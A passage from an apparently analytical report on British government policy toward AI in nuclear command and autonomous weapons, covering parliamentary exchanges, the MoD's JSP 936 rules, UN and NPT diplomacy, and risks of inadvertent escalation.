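Some members of the committee, however, may have wanted less than the wording of recommendation 19 demanded. On the day the committee published its findings, Lord Lisvane told Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI "may feed into" political and military decisions, especially at a time of tension. He said the committee would not accept "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence in the nuclear sphere". Yet in April he listed the analysis of intelligence among the uses of AI in NC3, so a ban would presumably forbid it. Lord Hamilton, another member, told the House that human control must remain "an element" in the use of nuclear weapons, which is close to the ministry's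 own position.

The Earl of Minto, who replied for the government, spoke about "autonomous nuclear weapons", which he said Lord Lisvane and Lord Hamilton had raised, and called on other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment. Lord Lisvane had asked about AI throughout the command system, so an assurance about who controls the weapons did not answer his question.

### The case against a total ban

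The ministry had better arguments against a ban than the ones it used, and the strongest concerns cyberattacks. Lincoln told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the ministry faced nearly 7 million a day. No staff could examine that many by hand, and attackers will use AI whether or not Britain does. A ban that stopped the ministry from using AI to protect its nuclear networks could make the faked warning that King feared more likely.

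The boundaries of NC3 are also hard to draw. The radar at RAF Fylingdales in North Yorkshire scans for missiles for Britain and the United States, but it also tracks satellites and debris in orbit. If AI helps its operators identify a piece of an old rocket, it is debatable whether they have used AI in nuclear command. Britain also relies on American satellites for warning of launches, and it cannot decide what software the United States uses to interpret the data.

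A total ban had little chance of international support, as a UN vote after the reply confirmed. In late 2025 the General Assembly considered a resolution that called for human control and oversight of NC3, including systems that use AI, but not for the removal of AI. According to the United Nations, Britain was one of nine states to vote against the draft. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. Governments that would not vote for human control and oversight are unlikely to ban AI from their command systems altogether.

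The difficulty of verifying a ban on AI is a weaker argument for the ministry than it looks, because inspectors could not verify human political control either. Britain still asks other nuclear states to promise such control, presumably because it thinks an unverifiable promise is better than none. It could hardly reject a promise about AI for being hard to verify.

There was also room between a total ban and the ministry's answer. Britain could have proposed that no state let AI recommend a nuclear launch, or that a source without AI should confirm any warning before it reached a leader. It could have taken up the proposal by Johnson and King to forbid attacks on other states' command systems. Johnson had also suggested rules on backup systems, on who answers for errors, and on how software should behave when it meets something unfamiliar. (Engineers hope for "graceful degradation", in which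 performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Johnson thought this rather optimistic for a nuclear crisis.)

Any of these would have addressed part of the committee's concern while letting the ministry use AI to defend its networks. The committee asked for too much, but the ministry's commitment was inadequate because it covered only the final decision.

### What ministers have said since

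Members of both Houses have since tried to find out whether Britain already uses AI in its nuclear systems. In February 2025, Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked who was working on putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and whether the government had commissioned research to identify the riskiest uses. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Coaker gave no details but said that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, without saying who was doing it.

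The UK Defence Journal reported this exchange under the headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, which went well beyond what Lord Coaker had said. He said that only the prime minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but he did not rule out AI in any part of the system that supports that decision.

In May 2025 Cartlidge, a former minister by then in opposition, asked more directly whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or nuclear policy, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*. The committee had not asked him about the subject in public in 2023. Luke Pollard did not answer yes or no, but said that routine operations met "the highest standards and controls" and that research on the risks was under way, according to Parallel Parliament.

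According to Parallel Parliament, Pollard used almost the same words on 2 March 2026, when another member asked about safeguards for AI in the missile submarine force's systems. He added that further comment would harm the effectiveness of the armed forces. That is a good reason not to describe a particular radar program or network defence, but a weaker one for refusing to say whether AI may advise a prime minister to launch, since an enemy would learn very little from a general rule about how to attack the system. Pollard again described the research as under way, just over a year after Lord Coaker had done so, and gave no findings or completion date.

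## British diplomacy on human control of nuclear weapons

Ministers won't say whether Britain already uses AI in its nuclear systems, but outsiders can check one claim in their answer to recommendation 19. The Ministry of Defence wrote that Britain was "actively encouraging other nuclear states" to make a similar commitment to human political control. The public record supports this only in part. Britain joined France and the United States in a promise that goes further than the one in the reply, and has repeated it since. There is much less evidence that Britain pressed China or Russia to follow. It has not led any effort towards the prohibition the committee wanted, and in 2025 it voted against a much weaker text.

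Much of this diplomacy takes place around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea says it has left. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree a final document by consensus, so any one government can block wording it opposes.

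### The three-state paper of 2022

On 29 July 2022, six weeks after the ministry published its Defence AI Strategy, Britain, France and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to that year's review conference. The three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" national decisions to use nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy. They did not mention AI, so the promise applies to any kind of automation, including older software that follows fixed rules.

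The word "informing" extends the three-state promise to the critical steps that lead up to an order to use nuclear weapons, which human political control does not cover. If software alone decided that a radar track was a missile and sent the warning straight to the prime minister, Britain would still have human political control. But it would arguably have broken the three-state promise, because nobody took part in a step that was critical to informing the decision.

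The word "executing" also helps clarify a case that the reply left unclear, in which a prime minister orders in advance that software should fire a missile if London is destroyed. Firing the missile is critical to executing that decision, so the three-state wording would require a person to be involved.

The three-state promise is weaker in one respect, because it does not require control by elected leaders. The paper refers to "sovereign decisions" and lets each country choose who makes them, which could be a general.

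Both promises are vague. The three governments did not explain which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough. An officer who looks at a computer's warning for two seconds and forwards it could count as involved. The three-state promise, like the British one, allows AI in any part of nuclear command, provided people remain involved in the critical actions.

The three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. Christopher King of the United Nations asked for something similar in his evidence to the committee a year later. Britain is better placed than most nuclear powers to keep this promise. According to the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), its submarines on patrol are at "several days' notice to fire", which gives leaders more time to decide. But a government could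 presumably shorten the notice in a crisis.

The ministry did not mention the three-state paper in its answer to recommendation 19. It quoted the narrower commitment from June 2022, although Britain had since promised in the paper to keep humans involved in the warnings and advice that worried the committee. British policy as a whole therefore leaves a smaller gap between control of the weapons and control of the systems behind them than the reply suggests. Citing the paper would have given the committee a better answer, though still not the one it wanted. The ministry may have left it out because the Foreign Office, not the ministry, presents Britain's NPT policy to Parliament.

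### What other nuclear powers have promised

By mid-2026, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had made some commitment to human control. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which also covers India and Pakistan.

| State | Date | What people must control | Does it cover warnings and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, restated in 2026 | Informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and carrying them out | Yes |
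| Britain and France | 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Yes, the critical ones |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, under military and political leaders | Unclear |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Unclear |
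| Pakistan | 2024 | The same as Britain and France, through a summit text it endorsed | Yes, the critical ones |

China made its commitment on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is closer to human political control than to the three-state promise, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. China could let software assess a warning without any human check and still keep this commitment. A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China wrote more broadly that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, but added no detail about nuclear command.

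Britain said it was encouraging a statement of this kind, but the United States obtained it, in a meeting between Biden and Xi. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department had publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise made by the United States, Britain and France. No public record has come to light of British involvement in the agreement between Biden and Xi.

British influence is easier to argue for in Pakistan's case. In September 2024 a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action", which repeats the three-state wording on nuclear weapons almost exactly. Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. Pakistan, a nuclear power outside the NPT, had therefore endorsed wording that Britain had helped to put forward. How much credit Britain deserves is unclear, because the American nuclear policy review of October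 2022 uses nearly the same words and the phrase may well be American in origin.

The commitments do not amount to an agreement. The Arms Control Association found no shared definitions, no shared limits on how AI tools may be used, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Each government can therefore decide for itself whether it is keeping its commitment.

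### The talks among the five

The obvious place for Britain to encourage China and Russia is the P5 Process, a series of confidential talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Britain started it in 2009 and chaired it before and during the 2026 review conference.

In the draft national report of March 2025, the UK Government wrote that it had attended several of these meetings since Russia invaded Ukraine, most recently in December 2024. It blamed the invasion for limiting progress and said the talks were not a format for negotiating binding measures. It did not mention AI or human control when describing the talks or listing steps Britain had taken to reduce nuclear risk. It wrote only that the prime minister's sole authority over the weapons "ensures that political control is always maintained".

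The government warned that the draft left out some topics for lack of space, and it published a final version in February 2026. The Foreign Office minister Doughty (2026) announced that version in a written statement to the Commons, which said that advances in "disruptive technologies" had worsened nuclear risks. The statement does not mention AI or human control, but it is a short summary, so the omission is weak evidence about British priorities.

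That April, Sahil Shah wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) of "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI was changing relations among nuclear powers. The five states had mostly described what they saw as the causes of risk, on which they were unlikely to agree. Western governments were keeping their dealings with Russia to a minimum, and Britain had been cautious about adding subjects to the agenda. Shah wanted Britain to use its position as chair to bring technologists into the delegations, perhaps set up a working group on AI, and seek common minimum standards for human control.

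Shah's account suggests that AI was not a regular subject of the talks, though a British official could still have raised it at a meeting or in private. British Pugwash (2026), a group of scientists and others who work on disarmament, recorded a suggestion made at a forum in Parliament in March that human control over nuclear operations was among the things Britain "could support" at the coming conference.

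The ministry's claim is true in a modest sense, because Britain has promoted its own commitment in public. In the 2022 strategy, it urged other nuclear states to make similar promises, and the Earl of Minto did so again in the Lords in April 2024. The joint paper proposed human control as one of several measures that the whole review conference might endorse. Ministers from the three countries drew attention to it in a statement that the UK Government published in August 2022.

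"Actively" implies something more, such as approaches to particular governments or a proposal in the talks. No known public record shows that Britain approached China or Russia on this subject, though it may still have done so, since diplomats often do such work quietly. But the government could say when and with whom it raised the matter without revealing anything about how its own systems work.

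### The General Assembly vote of 2025

On 1 December 2025 Britain voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, as did France, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and three states without nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. Mexico had proposed the resolution in October, and Arms Control Today described it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of this use of AI. It passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

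The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight. It also urges any nuclear-weapon state that has not yet done so to publish a policy saying that command systems using AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks these states to report, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they put the policy into practice.

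The preamble notes the British and French commitment and quotes the 2022 wording. Britain therefore voted against a text that cited British policy and asked other nuclear powers to adopt a similar one. The ministry had told the committee that Britain was encouraging those powers to do much the same.

France explained the vote on 31 October on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers the subject in just three sentences. The three allies said they could not support the resolution because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and then repeated their 2022 promise.

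The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better ways to verify that a state has given up its weapons. It omits better early warning and protection against hackers, which Lord Lisvane himself had listed as possible gains. But this is a weak reason for voting no, since a government that agrees with what a resolution asks for can vote yes and record its regrets, or abstain. China abstained, for similar reasons according to RSIS.

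The three allies' explanation left out a better objection, which is that the resolution covers whole systems while their own promise covers only "actions critical to" a nuclear decision. A program that automatically cuts off intruders, for example, is part of a command network, and Britain might reasonably want it to act before a person has checked. The word "oversight" probably allows this, since people can supervise a program without approving each step, but a government could fairly have asked for clearer wording.

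Russia objected for a different reason. According to RSIS, it said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The five are not holding such discussions, which makes the argument less convincing.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether states have voted on it again.

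### The 2026 review conference

The NPT conference in New York ran from late April to 22 May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports unusually broad early support for a proposal that people must keep control of nuclear command. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all backed some version of it. Russia called the reference unnecessary, although its own national report to the conference had affirmed the decisive role of human judgement. The reference was dropped from the text.

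Sethi and Samudra concluded that the nuclear-armed states as a group wanted to keep human control as a bargaining chip. Their evidence does not establish this, because the only objection they describe is Russia's, and InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. There is still some reason to suspect the others, because Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing the number and importance of their weapons. But their article does not mention AI, and none of these accounts makes Britain's position on the human control text clear.

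No known public record shows Britain proposing language on AI in nuclear command at the conference either. A document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes two papers that Britain submitted alone, on good practice in the peaceful use of nuclear technology and a task force on nuclear regulation. The UK Government noted the opportunities AI offered in a May statement, while discussing the inspections that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. On 21 May, Flatoff and Kimball reported, Britain joined France and the United States in calling for all five nuclear-weapon states to hold talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". Such talks would be a good place to discuss AI in nuclear command, if they took place.

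The lost sentence would not have taken effect even if Russia had accepted it, because the conference ended without an agreed document. The main cause was a dispute over a paragraph on Iran. Members will hold the next review conference in 2031, with a first preparatory meeting in 2028.

### No campaign for a ban

There is no known public record of Britain proposing the prohibition the committee wanted, either in the NPT or at the General Assembly. Ministers never promised to propose one.

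Britain has not consistently supported a modest standard of human control over nuclear weapons. It supported the standard in 2022, when it helped to write the text, and at the 2024 summit, but voted against it when Mexico wrote the text and most countries voted in favour. This record weakens the argument that Britain was right to work for a modest standard because a ban had no chance.

In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked the Foreign Office how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. As reported in Anderson and Kumaran's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the minister cited a UN resolution on military AI that Britain had co-sponsored, the series of summits that produced the 2024 blueprint, and work with NATO, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

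## Whether the ministry's rules on human control address escalation

The Ministry of Defence sets the rules for its own AI weapons, whatever British diplomats say abroad. Its standard is "context-appropriate human involvement". In its reply to the committee, the ministry said that qualified people exercise judgement at many points in a system's life to "influence, direct or limit" what it does. By this definition, both an engineer who sets a weapon's limits and the officer who switches it on are involved.

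The ministry wrote its AI rules to ensure that weapons work, that people use them lawfully and that someone is accountable. The rules should prevent some accidental escalation. They do much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because they do not require anyone to consider how an opponent will react to a weapon that works as designed.

### From design to review after use

If the Royal Navy wanted an AI-controlled gun that shoots down drones and missiles by itself, the gun would go through eight stages. The ministry described them in its reply, at the hearing recorded in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), and in the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Officials call the rulebook Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936.

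1. Design: engineers define the conditions in which the gun should work, decide which tasks people will keep, and look for hazards that the AI introduces. They must identify everyone it could affect, including the people it attacks.
2. Testing: testers must show that the gun works throughout those conditions and in realistic unusual cases, and that it behaves safely when it meets something outside them.
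3. Article 36 review: lawyers and other staff decide whether international law would forbid the gun.
4. Operator training: crews learn how the gun works, where it fails, how to override it and what the law requires.
5. Rules of engagement: commanders receive instructions on when they may use force. A new AI system may require officials to reassess these.
6. Targeting: staff check that a target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. For an automatic gun, they do most of this in advance by choosing its settings.
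7. Use: the crew switch the gun on and monitor it. They must take it out of use if it behaves unacceptably.
8. Review after use: crews report what happened, investigators examine accidents and engineers update the software.

Several of these stages deal with opponents, but only as a threat to the gun. Designers have to consider whether an enemy could hack it or feed it misleading data, but not what a foreign government will think when it sees the gun fire.

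Two paragraphs of JSP 936 come close to addressing escalation. In paragraph 82 the UK Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures", meaning trouble that appears only when several systems interact. That could describe two automatic defences firing at each other, but the paragraph concerns systems that are becoming more interconnected, so it probably refers to British and allied ones. In paragraph 193 the ministry advises teams to analyse the "reasonably predictable behaviours of the entities with which the AI interacts", including in hostile conditions. A careful team could count an enemy commander as one of those entities. The ministry words this advice with "should", which it uses for good practice, rather than "must", which it uses for orders.

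Escalation is most likely to come up in the rules of engagement, which governments have long used to keep wars limited. During the Korean War, the US government forbade its pilots to bomb bases in China. The ministry keeps its current rules secret, and they may well contain such limits. But these rules are instructions for people, and an automatic gun follows only the limits that somebody has turned into settings, such as a maximum range. An instruction to avoid provoking the other side is very hard to turn into a setting. The British inquiry into the Patriot battery that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 listed the battery's rules of engagement and its crew's training among the contributing factors.

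Monitoring has a similar weakness. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an AI system that tested well can fail six months into use because conditions change and adversaries adapt. Good monitoring should detect a fall in accuracy, but the crew's performance data would not show that a perfectly accurate gun had become more dangerous because relations with a neighbouring country had worsened.

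### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In Britain, staff at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre lead these reviews. James Cartlidge, then procurement minister, could not tell the committee how long a review usually takes. He said an urgent review could be very quick, while one for a complex weapon could take far longer.

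Lord Browne asked whether a "black box", a system that even its builders do not understand, could pass review. Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, did not answer yes or no, but told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that people needed to understand how a weapon operated and that it had to be reliable. A year later, in JSP 936, the ministry accepted that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision by a machine learning system, and said that the system's performance is what matters. These positions are compatible if reviewers can understand a weapon's general behaviour without being able to explain each decision.

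The individual shot matters a great deal for escalation, though. If a British ship fires on another country's aircraft by mistake, that country's government will want to know why. An admiral who can say only that the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time will find it harder to convince that government it was an accident than one who can explain why the ship fired.

A weapon whose software keeps learning after it enters service may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. In recommendation 22 the committee asked the government to set thresholds for a new review. The Ministry of Defence replied that one would be appropriate after "material changes", but did not say which changes count as material. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes had told the committee that officials were considering how to check such weapons in the field, and added, "We are probably not there yet".

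Lord Browne also asked when the ministry would resume publishing the results of its reviews. Cartlidge said publication was subject to national security. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether reviewers ever mention escalation, though reviewers would have little legal reason to do so.

### Why a lawful weapon can escalate a crisis

Lincoln listed four principles of international humanitarian law (IHL) that the ministry applies to weapons. Suppose Britain is fighting a limited war at sea against a nuclear-armed state, and the automatic gun on a British frigate destroys one of that state's reconnaissance drones. The shot complies with all four:

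- Necessity: the drone was helping enemy ships find the frigate.
- Distinction: the drone belonged to the enemy's armed forces.
- Proportionality: there were no civilians nearby.
- Humanity: the drone had no crew, so nobody suffered.

A British crew might use a gun to destroy an enemy drone that is patrolling the waters where the enemy keeps its missile submarines. The enemy's leaders may conclude that Britain is about to attack the submarines, and prepare to use the missiles before they lose them. The war would then be much more dangerous, even though the gun worked and the crew obeyed the law.

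International humanitarian law (IHL) does not prevent escalation because it requires weighing an attack's military advantage against the harm to civilians, not against the chance of a wider war. It still reduces the risk of escalation to some extent by limiting civilian deaths, which often lead to demands for revenge.

A separate body of law, based on the United Nations Charter, governs when a state may use force, and it is more relevant to escalation. A state defending itself may use only necessary and proportionate force. But whether force is necessary and proportionate depends on the circumstances of the crisis, which lawyers cannot know when they review a weapon years earlier. Each side may also honestly believe it is acting in self-defence, as the invented countries of Arden and Belmark did.

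### Who approves what under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence promised the rulebook in its reply and published the current version in November 2024. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that AI bought from companies had to meet the rulebook's standards. He also called it the "principal policy framework" for responsible AI, so the ministry is unlikely to have a more important AI rulebook that covers escalation.

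Under JSP 936, each use of AI receives a rating for ethical risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | Committees that oversee equipment or spending for the whole ministry |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

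The rating measures the risk that remains once safeguards are working. This is sensible for most purposes, since good safeguards may make a dangerous machine safe enough. But the safeguards in JSP 936 mostly concern civilians, British personnel and reliability. Officials could rate the frigate's gun as a moderate risk because it is accurate and there are few civilians at sea, and then no minister would need to approve it. The ministry gives AI that applies force "special attention", but such a project has to go to the central AI policy unit only if its ethical risk is high enough.

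The timing of the ratings is also a problem. Officials rate a project at the outset and again if its scope or outputs change materially, but the risk of escalation depends more on where the weapon goes than on the project. A gun that is harmless on a test range off Wales could start a war in the Taiwan Strait. JSP 936 does not require a new rating each time a ship sails to a more dangerous place. Repeating the full procedure each time would be impractical, but a commander could answer a short question about how nearby forces are likely to react in an afternoon.

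The public part of JSP 936 does not mention the escalation of conflicts, strategic stability or nuclear weapons. A second part contains the detailed questions that officials ask when they rate a project. The public cannot read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of cards on military AI ethics. Those questions may cover escalation. If they do, it is odd that the ministry left the subject out of the public part, which lists harms as remote from the battlefield as the loss of cultural heritage.

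The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how 17 defence organisations began to apply the rules. Each of them, including the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The ministry said its work was at a "formative stage" and that the most serious shortage was of qualified staff. It left the wider effects of adopting AI out of the document, which uses "escalation" only to mean passing a problem to someone more senior.

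The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years. That period ended in November 2026, and no revised version is known to have appeared by early December.

### Lord Houghton's plea for looser rules

At the September 2023 hearing, Lord Houghton, a former chief of the defence staff, worried that the ministry's rules might be too strict. He told Cartlidge that most of the committee's evidence had described obstacles to using AI. He thought armed forces would gain most from using these weapons where the technology was riskiest, and that many opponents, including armed groups, would not care about ethics. He asked whether the ministry should suggest ways to "cut some sort of slack" in the rules.

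Cartlidge called this an excellent question but did not propose any changes. He said Britain must "in no way act naively" and must exploit AI as far as international law allowed. Copinger-Symes added that "international humanitarian law does not ask us to lose". He praised soldiers for experimenting, failing quickly, learning and trying again, and wanted the ministry to buy equipment the same way.

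Lord Houghton had a point about caution, because people can die when a weapon arrives too late or commanders are afraid to switch it on. JSP 936 later allowed some of the flexibility he wanted. It permits ethical risks to be traded against military needs when necessary, as long as a senior officer ensures that the trade-off is identified and managed.

But his argument works best when the people who take the risk are also the ones who benefit. A commander who tries an unproven drone against an armed group may lose the drone or the battle. If the same drone provokes a nuclear power, people who had no say in the decision suffer most of the harm. Failing fast is also a poor method when the first failure may leave no chance to learn from it. Nobody at the hearing made this objection.

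### One command for a whole swarm

Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked ministers about a hypothetical attack on Britain by 100,000 small drones. In his example, a British officer responds by releasing a swarm of defensive drones, which then decide for themselves how to fight. He asked whether the officer's single command would count as enough human involvement.

The question was realistic, because the United States had just announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. Cartlidge said such systems could help compensate for Britain's lack of numbers, and that the swarm arrangement would "arguably" be lawful if designers set tight limits. Lord Fairfax pressed him, saying that the drones would be fully autonomous once released. Lincoln answered that human involvement covered the weapon's whole life, including its design, and turned to the example of Patriot batteries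 in Ukraine. Neither Cartlidge nor Lincoln said that one command would be too little human control.

This seems legally reasonable, because the swarm would be destroying machines that were attacking Britain, but escalation is harder to rule out. If the British swarm also has 100,000 drones, each drone chooses one target, and 99.9 per cent choose correctly, the other 100 will attack the wrong thing. The ministry accepted in JSP 936 that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall result is acceptable. But in a crisis, one error that sinks a crewed ship could matter more than all the swarm's other choices.

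The swarm could also escalate the conflict without making any mistakes. Its drones might follow the attackers back to the ships that launched them and strike those too, since the ships are lawful targets. An officer who meant to defend Britain from machines would then have killed hundreds of sailors, and the accountability the ministry requires would come only after their deaths.

Designers could reduce both dangers by confining the swarm to a fixed area, making it land after 20 minutes, and forbidding it to attack anything likely to have people on board. The enemy's ships would then survive to launch another wave, and a government might decide that it could not accept this. These limits fit the ministry's idea of human involvement very well, so the idea could help to prevent escalation, provided that the people who set the limits have to think about escalation.

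### More autonomy where speed matters

In paragraph 19 of the reply, the Ministry of Defence said that the degree of human involvement might vary, and that a battle at sea or a "high-speed defensive air system" might justify more autonomy than a "complex urban environment". In a city, software might mistake civilians for fighters, whereas a missile flying at a warship is hard to mistake for anything harmless and leaves almost no time for people to discuss a response.

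The risk of escalation follows nearly the reverse order. In a city, British forces may be fighting an armed group that has no navy or nuclear weapons. At sea and in the air, they are more likely to meet the forces of another state, sometimes a nuclear power. The ministry would therefore allow the most autonomy where a mistaken shot could have the gravest political consequences and people would have the least time to stop an exchange of fire. The factors it listed for deciding the right degree of human involvement included the environment, the threat and the risks of a system's behaviour, but not the opponent's likely reaction.

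The ministry still has a strong case that automatic defences save lives. In May 1982 an Argentine missile hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, killing 20 people. The crew had neither fired at the missile nor launched decoys. People under pressure also fire when they should not. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They thought it was a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

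Lincoln told the committee that a cold, wet, tired and hungry soldier is more likely to make mistakes, and that AI can provide better information. In the foreword to JSP 936, the ministry gave reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of tasks where a machine can take the risk instead of a person. The committee concluded that AI weapons might reduce casualties.

A defence only has to destroy what is coming at it for any of this. A rule could let a fast system shoot down missiles and drones by itself but require a person to approve any attack on the launcher. If Arden and Belmark had followed such a rule, they would have lost one stray drone and nobody would have died. A ship that waits for permission to attack the launcher may face more missiles, but its automatic defences can keep firing at them while it waits.

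Ministers came close to this idea when Lord Fairfax asked whether defensive AI might be more acceptable than offensive AI. Cartlidge said that the same law applied to both, and Lincoln warned against a "binary conclusion". They were right about the law, and the same missile can often be used for either defence or attack. But the distinction between stopping an attack and striking back is much clearer than the one between defensive and offensive AI, and it is very useful for preventing escalation.

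### The dispute over a definition

The government rejected the committee's definitions of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) mainly because it feared that campaigners would use them to argue for a ban. The hearing also showed a more basic disagreement about what counts as human control.

Phalanx, the Royal Navy's automatic gun, arguably fits the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, because it can find and fire at targets by itself once the crew have switched it on. Cartlidge said Phalanx was not fully autonomous, because a commander has to decide to switch it on. He used "fully autonomous" to mean a weapon that could "choose to come on and engage".

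If switching a weapon on counts as human control, hardly any weapon would be fully autonomous, since armed forces have little use for one that switches itself on. Cartlidge repeated Britain's assurance that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to acquire any. Under that definition, Britain could keep its word and still buy almost any weapon it might want, including Lord Fairfax's swarm.

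The government refused in its reply to adopt a definition of autonomous weapon systems, but ministers had been less opposed to one at the hearing five months earlier. Cartlidge read out the American definition, which resembles the committee's, and called it helpful. Lincoln said that a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too restrictive.

In JSP 936, the ministry then told its staff that an autonomous system acts on broad goals set by people and can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry said it wrote this description so that staff could apply the right rules to these systems, which is much the same reason the committee had given for wanting a definition. The description covers everything from delivery robots to missiles and does not bind anyone outside the ministry.

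The government fairly objected that the committee's wording ignored the limits people set on a weapon beforehand. But defining a weapon does not ban it, so the government could have adopted the committee's definitions and said in the same paragraph that such weapons are lawful when people control them properly.

### The dispute over a treaty

In recommendation 25 the committee called for swift agreement on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Ministry of Defence answered that international humanitarian law was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". It preferred to continue talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In 2023 Britain had co-sponsored draft articles in those talks on weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and joined 51 other states in a statement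 on human responsibility. It had also agreed to a mandate for experts to draft elements of an instrument, which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

The talks work by consensus, and Lord Browne told ministers that Russia had in effect used this rule as a veto. Cartlidge acknowledged the difficulty but thought the forum had made a lot of progress. His optimism now looks misplaced. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the convention's 128 member states failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Support for a treaty was still wide. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer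 Robots, counted 98 states in favour during the conference.

The ministry was right that IHL already applies to AI weapons, but existing law is less useful if states disagree about how much human control it requires. A treaty could settle that question. But the treaty the committee wanted would probably have done little about escalation, because its main purpose was to establish what a weapon needs to comply with IHL and to ban weapons that cannot. The automatic defences of Arden and Belmark fired only at military targets, so the treaty could have allowed both.

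## Faster targeting and parliamentary scrutiny since 2024

No treaty or published rule requires British officials to consider how an opponent will react to a fast weapon that works properly, so it is up to Parliament to ask whether they have. Members of the Lords raised the subject in April 2024, and the minister did not answer. The government has since begun to build a "digital targeting web" to help all the armed forces find and attack targets faster. No parliamentary committee is known to have examined whether the web could escalate a conflict.

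### The Lords debate of April 2024

Sixteen members spoke in the debate of 19 April, which lasted less than two hours on a Friday afternoon. Baroness Hodgson, a Conservative who had served on the committee, asked whether faster analysis would lead to escalation because people would have "a lack of time to consider repercussions", according to Hansard. She mentioned Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets in Gaza, whose users had reportedly spent 20 seconds considering each target.

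Her question went beyond recommendation 18, which covered only autonomous weapons. Lavender suggests targets to people and does not fire weapons itself. She warned that people would approve its suggestions too quickly.

Three other members touched on the subject. Lord Lisvane did so only when discussing nuclear command. Viscount Waverley, a crossbencher, expected "machine-speed warfare" and wanted states to set up emergency communication channels so that they could talk before an automatic exchange went too far. Lord Clement-Jones put escalation first in his list of serious risks, but none of the seven questions he then asked the minister was about it.

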